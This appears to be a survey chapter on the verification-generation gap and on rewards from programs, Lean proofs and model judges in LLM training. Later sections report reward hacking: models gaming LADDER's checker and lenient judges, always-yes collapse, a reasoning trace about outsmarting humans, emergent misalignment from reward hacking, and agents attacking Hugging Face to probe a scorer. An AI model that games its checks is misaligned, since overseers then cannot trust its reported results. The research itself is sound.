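Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models released up to 2024, using 128 responses per question. On the math sets GSM8K and MATH, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The smallest models had almost none, although a separate table lists gaps of 0.2 to 3.4 points for Qwen2-0.5B. The relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. The plain gap did not, partly because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

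Two other tasks show how far computation and accuracy can diverge. Natural Questions asks for facts, and the Sudoku puzzles use 4×4 grids.

| Model | Natural Questions accuracy | Gap in points | Sudoku accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

A program can check a completed Sudoku grid with a few simple comparisons, but the smaller models could not do it reliably enough to improve their answers. The 72B model, however, nearly tripled its accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the small models' pretraining data included examples of people checking math but rarely of anyone checking a Sudoku.

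They conclude that factual questions have no significant gap, because a model either learned the fact or didn't. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap in a more controlled experiment. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than they forgot how to recognize them.

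These results can be consistent if the gap appears only for facts a model has partly learned. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognize the best-documented facts, could only recognize others, and could do neither for the most obscure. But recognition is an easier test than filtering, because guessing "yes" or "no" is right half the time. Suppose a model recalls 5% of a set of facts, accepts 75% of its right answers and accepts 25% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises its accuracy only from 5% to 14%.

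*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's original accuracy, as in the worked example. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the generator, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. They were also larger on math and logic tasks than on the others.

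For Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, self-checking added very little. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering, so a second check finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are weak evidence of real checking, but Lu and colleagues' suggestion would explain the larger gaps in the older models that Song and colleagues studied. However, *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that verifiers typically did better than generators, including when one model did both.

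Verifier gain can also overstate the value of a check for training, because it pools the answers to all the questions in a benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% on a hard one. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. Yet it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question, so in GRPO all the rollouts for each question would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. Song and colleagues avoid this by filtering the answers to each question separately.

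For label-free training, a verifier also has to be more accurate than majority voting, not just a single answer. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own checks with its majority votes. Labels from the checks were up to about 5 points more accurate when agreement among the answers was low, but had almost no advantage when agreement was medium or high. The checks therefore help least with the confident errors that voting reinforces most strongly.

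The gap also shrinks when a model trains repeatedly on answers it has checked itself. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K answers that the models had produced and accepted, and the gap was almost zero after two or three rounds for both large and small models. Combining several kinds of check raised the gap for Qwen2-72B to 3.7 points, from at most 2.5 with a single kind. This helps because different kinds of check often disagree, so an output that passes all of them is more likely to be right.

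### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it will be to train AI to do it. According to his "verifier's law", AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for such training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

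As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. Solved benchmarks would then mostly be easy to verify even if verifiability had no effect on training. The law is more convincing as a description of what reinforcement learning needs. Fast, accurate checks allow many useful updates, which is consistent with the theory of Rad and colleagues.

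The condition that a task be solvable matters a great deal, even when answers are easy to check. A program can check a proposed factorization of Cook's 2,000-digit product almost instantly, but a policy that never guesses the factors gets no reward. A ranking score could help with some tasks by rewarding partial progress, but in factoring, a guess numerically close to a factor is no more useful than any other wrong guess.

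Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of program tests. Writing an answer key is the labeling that label-free training is supposed to avoid. The verifier's law therefore covers ordinary RLVR, which depends on such preparation, as well as tasks like Countdown, where the rules alone are enough to check an answer.

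An earlier version of the argument was about people checking a model's work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Jan Leike observes that people struggle to find subtle bugs in a large codebase, but can more easily judge whether a bug that a model points out is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but even they seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not express. The results support using models to find flaws, which is different from using them to confirm that there are none.

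### The case against a general rule

The LessWrong writer johnswentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the comparison with NP is circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that solutions in general are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

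Several replies object that the example changes the task. In Countdown, the generator has to answer a question it is given, whereas in the halting example it can choose any program it likes and the verifier must handle all of them. One reply compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A borderline pile is hard to measure, but the person who asked can request a taller one. In the same way, a verifier can reject any program unless it can easily confirm that the program halts.

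Another reply is that the generator should supply a proof. For example, a generator can multiply the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051. Confirming from 8,051 alone that it is a product of exactly two primes requires factoring it, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers. If the generator also supplies 83 and 97, the verifier needs only one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

A practical way to design rewards follows from both replies. A trainer can run each program for one second and give a reward only if it finishes. This verifier accepts no program that runs forever, so b is 0 and J equals the share of halting programs that finish in time. The policy then learns to write programs that are easy to check, but good outputs that are hard to check get no reward and become rarer. Reddy M and Karmakar call a similar drawback the "legibility tax": a format that is easy to check may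 leave out sound intuitions that are hard to formalize.

In response, johnswentworth points to an adversary who looks for errors the verifier will miss. Asking for a clearer answer doesn't help if a wrong answer already looks clear. Reinforcement learning creates similar pressure without hostile intent, because it strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. Rejecting doubtful outputs therefore works only if the verifier's doubts are reliable, as they are with the one-second limit.

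### An essay, a bug-free program and a long-term plan

Wei gives the factual essay as an example of a task where checking can take longer than writing. A model can write 40 factual claims in seconds, while a fact-checker needs to find evidence for each one. Citations help because the fact-checker can read the cited source instead of searching for evidence, but they do not show what the essay leaves out.

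Small errors in checking also accumulate. Suppose a verifier accepts 99% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and rewards an essay only if it accepts all 40 claims. It accepts 67% of flawless essays and 14% of those with one false claim, so J is 0.53. If it accepts only 95% of true claims, those rates fall to 13% and 3%, and J falls to 0.10. Rewarding the share of accepted claims avoids this drop, but a single false claim then lowers the expected reward by only about 0.02 at the 99% rate.

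A model that checks facts from memory has particular trouble with facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so a and b are nearly equal for such facts.

The claim that a program has no bugs is hard to check for another reason. One failing input proves that a bug exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. To show that there are no bugs, a verifier has to establish that no possible input fails. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a bug appears on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

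Leike's proposal helps find bugs, but an empty list of reported bugs does not show that none remain. A respondent to johnswentworth makes the same objection to repeatedly asking an AI for problems and fixing them. A formal proof can show that no bugs remain, since a proof checker can verify that a program meets its specification. But the specification must capture everything people want from the program, and writing it may be as much work as writing the code.

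Incomplete tests can still provide a useful reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that weak test suites had a positive J and that training with them did not increase the share of false positives (wrong programs that passed). That share mostly stayed flat, although the theory predicts that it should eventually disappear. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, so passing such tests does not show that the finished programs are free of bugs.

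A long-term plan is even harder to check. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. The outcome would provide an independent reward, but waiting years for each policy update is not feasible. If the plan involves competitors, it also has to work against many possible responses, and the plan alone does not prove that it does.

A trainer could reward early milestones or ask a model to predict whether the plan will work. These substitutes are fast enough for training, but they may favor plans that look good early and fail later. Measuring a and b for such a judge requires knowing which plans eventually succeeded. Nobody knows that yet for a new kind of plan, so when training begins, the trainer can't tell whether J is above zero.

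## Rewards from programs, puzzles, integrals and formal proofs

Integrals, short programs and formal proofs are much easier to judge than long-term plans, because a fixed procedure can check each attempt quickly. LADDER, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof each use such a procedure, instead of an answer key, to provide rewards for training. In all three, a language model writes or translates most of the practice problems.

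### Integrals checked with numbers

A policy that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing from it. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, therefore have a language model turn each hard integral into a set of easier ones. The model first lists possible changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. Each prompt then suggests three to five of these changes and asks for ten variants. The model goes on to write variants of the variants, up to three levels deep. The paper gives this example:

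$$\int\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx\;\to\;\int\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

Each integral should be easier than the one before, but the second is much harder than the first. The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the first integrand simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which is also the third integrand. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that they could not control difficulty well. In one experiment, about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, and many more were harder than the integrals they came from. The unsolvable variants wasted computation but did no other harm.

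To check a proposed antiderivative F of a function f, a program uses the fact that F(b) − F(a) must equal the integral of f from a to b. It picks five random points between −10 and 10 and places an interval of length 0.1 around each. On every interval, it compares the change in F with a numerical estimate of the integral, and it accepts F if the two never differ by more than 1%. For x cos x on the interval from 1.95 to 2.05, the numerical integral is −0.08327. Three candidates would give these results:

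| Proposed antiderivative | Change over the interval | Relative difference | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x + cos x | −0.08327 | 0% | Yes |
| x sin x − cos x | +0.09851 | 218% | No |
| 1.005 (x sin x + cos x) | −0.08369 | 0.5% | Yes |

One interval is enough to reject the sign error. The last candidate is slightly wrong everywhere, yet it would pass on all five intervals.

Random sampling can also miss an error. For example, x²/2 is an antiderivative of |x| only where x is positive, but it passes if all five sampled points are positive, which happens about 3% of the time. The right answer, x|x|/2, always passes, so training would still favor it once the policy had found it.

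In the first experiment, Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama 3.2 3B could not. They kept 100 for testing and generated about 5,000 training variants from the other ten. GRPO training on the variants raised Llama's test accuracy from 1% to 82%. With training on the ten original integrals instead, accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

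The paper attributes this difference to the gradual range of difficulty. But the variants also supplied about 500 times as many problems, and separating the two explanations would have required a run on thousands of unrelated integrals. Simonds and Yoshiyama also argue that the model gained new abilities, because the original model solved only 2% of the test integrals with ten attempts at each. But they had picked integrals that the original model could not solve, and Yue and colleagues found that base models often need tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake trained ones.

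The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model then trained on 9,000 variants of questions from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. On the 20 questions of the 2025 exam, its average score over three runs rose from 50% to 73%, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1.

Simonds and Yoshiyama then raised the score to 90% with a method called TTRL, which shares its name with the voting method of Zuo and colleagues but doesn't use voting. For each exam question the model still gets wrong, it writes about 800 variants and trains on them for 100 steps, with the numerical check as the reward. The question counts as solved if any attempt during those steps passes the check. The model therefore reached 90% with many attempts and a checker, while o1 had one attempt and no checker, a difference Simonds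 and Yoshiyama acknowledge. TTRL solved none of these questions when it started from the original model instead of the one trained with LADDER.

### Coding tasks settled by running the program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have a single policy write coding tasks and solve them. Each task involves a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and sorts the rest, so that the input [3, 1, 3] gives the output [1, 3]. The policy can practice on this program in three ways:

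| Task type | The solver sees | The solver supplies | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 1, 3] | The output | Compares it with [1, 3] |
| Abduction | The program and [1, 3] | An input | Runs the program on it and looks for [1, 3] |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program | Runs it on the inputs, including the hidden half |

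In abduction, [3, 1, 1] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 3], because both produce the required output.

For deduction tasks, the Python interpreter produces the reference answer by running the program on the input. The policy chooses only the program and the input, so it can't introduce an error into the answer the way SPICE's question writer can by misreading its document. Once the task exists, the solver's reward is therefore grounded in the program's actual output.

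Before accepting a task, the system confirms that the program runs without errors and avoids certain system packages. It also runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a random program has no single right output. Two runs are a weak test, because a program that returns one value 90% of the time and another 10% of the time still passes 82% of the time.

The policy also earns a reward for writing useful tasks. If the solver's average success rate on a task is r̄, the reward is

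$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. The formula instead pays most for the hardest task that the solver manages at least once. With eight attempts, one success earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5. Chance makes the paper's description more accurate than the formula suggests, because the solver will often fail all its attempts at a very hard task. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

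$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}]=(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

This is highest when p is about 26% with eight attempts and about 6% with 64, so measuring success more precisely would encourage harder tasks.

Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks and six math benchmarks. The overall average weights coding and math equally.

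| Starting model | Coding | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the score of 50.4 is 1.8 points higher than that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same start, so its lead depends on starting from the coding version. Among models that started from the coding version, the best one trained on human-written data reached 44.3.

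Math scores rose far more than coding scores, although training included no ordinary math problems. Some of this gain could be transfer from reasoning about programs, and some could be ability that the Qwen models already had, since random rewards also raise the math scores of some of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own trained version of the same base model, averages 46.7, almost the same as Absolute Zero. On Llama, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used human-written math problems with answers.

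Learning to write better tasks contributed little. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4 when it wrote tasks but wasn't trained to write them. Using only deduction tasks lowered the result to 43.3, so having several kinds of task mattered more.

The interpreter checks only the final answer. In one example from the Llama run, the model's reasoning included a plan to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". They do not know what it implies, but a trainer could not detect such text from a reward for correct outputs.

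### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its core program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if it follows from the axioms and from results the kernel has already accepted. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that Google DeepMind trained using Lean.

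AlphaProof builds a proof from *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, a step in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean adds p to the known facts and displays the remaining goals. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches.

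The training differs from GRPO. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, which favors short proofs. When the search completes a proof, the network learns to imitate its steps, and the system discards failed attempts. Before this stage, the network had learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.

Mathematicians had translated too few problems into Lean for training on this scale. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate them, starting from about 2,500 expert translations. It turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. The translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning run.

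Experts judged 60% of the translations correct on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 81.3% correct in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. The translation system had already applied its own safeguards, including a majority vote among candidate translations.

Training can tolerate these errors because AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove statements. For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n holds for ordinary whole numbers, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the claim fails for n = 0. If the translation doesn't account for this, a true statement becomes a false one. AlphaProof can still earn its reward by disproving the false statement, and what it learns about Lean is correct. It does not retry disproved statements, and it prioritizes statements it proves on some attempts but not on others.

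The table shows the share of problems solved on two sets of competition problems that people had translated into Lean. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

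The best earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. The extra training in the last two rows is also called TTRL. For each hard problem, a Gemini model generates hundreds of thousands of related statements, and AlphaProof trains on them, using Lean to check the proofs. This resembles Simonds and Yoshiyama's method and again involves no vote on the answer. Increasing the computation 1,000-fold, from 12 hours to 500 days, improves results by about 15 to 17 points.

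At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

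In 2026, formal proof was still a standard example of a reliable reward. He et al. present AlphaProof as the furthest development of the idea. Reddy M and Karmakar cite AlphaProof as evidence that a model can keep improving on its own output if the verifier is sound. They suggest that trainers use learned verifiers to extend coverage beyond what proof checkers can handle, and regularly correct those verifiers against the checkers.

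This approach is expensive and covers only part of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues expect that most academic groups could not afford to train on AlphaProof's scale. AlphaProof's problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematicians often have to invent new ones. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a model to grade proofs, so they need no translation into a formal language, but they lack the kernel's guarantee of correctness.

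### Do these checkers weaken as models improve?

The claim by He and colleagues that checkers do not weaken as models improve is close to true for Lean's kernel. Even a much stronger policy cannot get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other.

The software around the kernel also needs care. During the search, AlphaProof's environment temporarily marks some goals as solved so that it can work on the others separately. Standard Lean therefore checks each finished proof in a separate run, and another command confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

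In a larger version of Reddy M and Karmakar's program experiment, with about 10 billion possible programs, choosing the best of N candidates by running them also kept giving better results as N grew. A learned predictor did 94% as well as execution at first but only 32% as well with 4,096 candidates. Its picks stopped improving, whereas in the smaller experiment they had become worse. Both versions define a program's true quality by execution, so neither could reveal a case in which execution rewards the wrong thing.

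That can happen when the procedure is exact but its *specification*, the condition it tests, differs from what the trainer wants.

| Procedure | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown rules | The expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target | Nothing, because the rules define the task |
| Numerical integration | The answer agrees with the integral on five short intervals, within 1% | Small errors, and errors elsewhere |
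| Program tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
| Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement may not match the original problem |

Simonds and Yoshiyama report that in early versions, models exploited weaknesses in LADDER's checker by giving trivial answers that did not solve the integral. They added filters to reject these answers, but say the checker may still make mistakes.

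The tests in Absolute Zero's induction tasks can also be incomplete, because the policy chooses the inputs. If the program returns a number's absolute value and every chosen input is positive, a solution that returns the input unchanged will pass. The reward for writing tasks falls as more solutions pass, which discourages such weak tests to some extent.

Mistranslation matters more when someone wants to use a proof than in training. Suppose 60% of a system's translations are right, and it proves 30% of the correctly translated problems but 60% of the others, because the mistakes made them easier. Only 43% of its proofs are for the intended problem, although every proof is valid. A better prover could raise that share, but removing the error requires better translation. People make such mistakes too, and Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F, a public set of problems in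 Lean.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were broken.

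A fixed number of flawed tests becomes a larger problem as models improve. Suppose that a model never passes the 82 flawed tasks:

| Tasks the model solves | Tasks it fails | Share of failures with flawed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 33% |
| 70% | 150 | 55% |
| 80% | 100 | 82% |

The tests always give the same result for the same program, as He and colleagues' argument requires. But as the model improves, the tests are wrong on a growing share of the tasks it can still learn from, so a checker can become less useful without changing.

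Tests like these can also reject correct programs when they supply the reward in training. If a flawed test rejects all eight rollouts in a group, every reward is 0 and the task only wastes computation. But if all eight programs solve the problem and only one happens to match a detail that the test requires and the task doesn't specify, that program gets an advantage of +0.875 before any division, and the other seven get −0.125 each. The update then discourages seven correct programs and trains the model to guess the test's unstated requirements.

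A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass such a test by reproducing the unstated detail. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

Finding these flaws took an audit, because the scores alone don't show whether a program is wrong or the test rejected a correct one. Good tests therefore take human effort to write and to check.

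### When models learn to exploit the check

A test that rejects correct work mostly slows or distorts learning. A test that accepts bad work can also teach the model to look for mistakes in the test, although training on the weak test suites described earlier did not raise the share of wrong programs that passed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

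Anthropic studied the wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using environments from its actual model training. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to exploit the rewards on coding tasks also became *misaligned* outside those tasks, meaning that they behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

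If this effect is general, a trainer cannot measure the damage from an exploitable check just by counting the bad programs it accepts, because the model's behavior elsewhere may also have changed. Neither the reward nor a coding benchmark would detect that change.

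## Rewards from a model that checks its own answers

Many tasks have no program or formal language for checking whether an answer is right. A trainer can still use a language model to check each answer, and the most convenient choice is the model being trained. In *self-verification*, the policy answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing its answer. It judges whether the answer is correct, and the trainer uses that judgment as the reward.

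He et al. list this method among external rewards because it relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. But the reward is not grounded, because updates to the policy can change how it judges answers. The reward also depends only on the policy and the question, which makes it look more like an intrinsic reward.

The difference matters because the policy can raise such a reward in two ways. Let v_θ(x, y) be the probability that the policy, acting as judge, accepts rollout y. By the product rule, the gradient of the average reward is

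$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[v_\theta(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[v_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The first term makes accepted answers more common, and the second makes the judge accept more answers. With a separate judge, the second term is zero. The earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, gave an average reward of 0.41 at 30% accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would raise the reward to 0.62. Accepting every answer would raise it to 1 with no gain in accuracy.

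Ordinary GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it follows only the first term. The verdicts can still drift as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts.

### Judging its own Countdown solutions

He and colleagues tested self-verification on the number puzzle Countdown. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and used another 1,000 for validation. For comparison, they also trained the models with an entropy-based confidence reward and with gold rewards from a program.

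The paper's description of the self-verification reward is confusing. In it, the model evaluates its own solutions, but a ground-truth scoring function also determines whether an expression reaches the target. The verification prompts in the appendix don't resolve this. Most likely, the model's verdicts trained the policy and the scoring function only measured how often those verdicts were right. The paper lists training on the scoring function's reward as a separate run, and it calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". If the scoring function had supplied the reward, that reward would have matched the gold reward every time, and the wording of the verification prompt could not have affected the results.

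Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. *Reward accuracy*, the share of rollouts on which the training reward matches the gold reward, dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He et al. attribute the drop to the policy trying to exploit the judge. The gold reward rose throughout.

A reward accuracy above 50% is weaker evidence than it seems. If the policy solves a fraction g of the puzzles, and the judge accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

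$$\text{reward accuracy}=g\,a+(1-g)(1-b)$$

If a judge accepts every answer, its accuracy equals g, the share of puzzles the policy solves. Once the policy solves 60% of the puzzles, such a judge is right 60% of the time, even though it does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The rise in true reward is better evidence that the verdicts were informative, because a judge that accepts everything gives GRPO no signal.

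The smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, succeeded with only the second of two verification prompts. The first prompt listed four checks: the expression uses only the given numbers, uses each of them once, is valid, and equals the target. The second also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that was not an expression. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both prompts, rising from above 60% to above 80%.

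He et al. conclude that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions. However, the instruction-tuned model was also much better at the puzzles, with a starting accuracy above the base model's final accuracy, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of judging answers better from that of solving puzzles better.

Countdown is close to the best case for self-verification because the question contains everything the judge needs and the check is short. A program can also do the check perfectly, so Countdown is useful for measuring how accurate a model's verdicts are, but the task doesn't require them.

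### A frozen copy as judge

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had already used a model's verdicts as rewards on Countdown. Their judge was a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the policy started from, although the title suggests that the policy judged itself. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy could not influence it with persuasive explanations. This reward is grounded, and because the judge is fixed, the policy cannot raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

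Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, and under all of them the judge at first rejected nearly every wrong answer. With three of the prompts, the policy still learned to exploit the judge, later finding wrong answers that it accepted, and the judge's reward rose above the true reward. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program computed the reward.

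The researchers repeatedly revised that prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they could count because a program supplied the correct verdicts. On a task without such a program, a trainer would see the reward rise under all four prompts.

The frozen judge also worked on simple integrals. It wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones, so a − b was about 0.8. The policy kept improving even though false acceptances slowly became more common.

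In the next experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own practice integrals using the method from LADDER, and the frozen copy judged its solutions. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee rose by a reported 8%, to 43%, then leveled off. The exam has 20 questions, so the gain is fewer than two questions. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge was preventing further improvement.

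The gain was larger when GPT-4o judged the solutions of a different policy, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam and the policy scored 50%, but training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the policy's score to 67%. A judge can therefore improve a policy that solves more problems than the judge does, as expected from the asymmetry. LADDER's numerical check had raised a model with the same starting score to 73%. The difference may overstate how much the less reliable check reduced the gain, because the researchers stopped the GPT-4o run for lack of money while the policy was still improving.

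### When the judge accepts everything

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied self-verification on requests with several requirements, such as a request for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the judge answers them one at a time. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of items that the judge accepts, so a response earns 2/3 if the judge accepts two of three items.

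A checklist makes the judge's task easier. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of those that met every requirement and 34% of the others. When it judged requirements individually, it accepted 87% of those that were met and 28% of those that were not. The two measurements use different labels, and a judge of whole responses may reject some for real faults that the benchmark's program ignores. Still, training with checklists raised the policy's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for training with one verdict per response. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a single verdict worked slightly better.

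Those judges were separate from the policy, which was Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B. When the policy judged itself without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure *always-yes collapse*. The judge accepts almost every item whether or not the response satisfies it, so the reward rises while the responses get worse.

They give two reasons for it. One is *correlated priors*, meaning the judge starts with the same tendencies as the writer. A policy that miscounts sentences when it writes is likely to miscount them when it checks, so the judge is least reliable on the mistakes the policy makes most often. The other is *gradient coupling*, the second term in the gradient above. The objective does not favor better responses over more generous verdicts.

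In another experiment, they used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, which removes the coupling but keeps the shared tendencies. After 200 steps, the score was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start, compared with 82.4% when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. The frozen judge evidently provided almost no useful signal, and the large drop appeared only when the judge could change. However, the frozen run was half as long as the run with the changing judge, so its score might have declined later.

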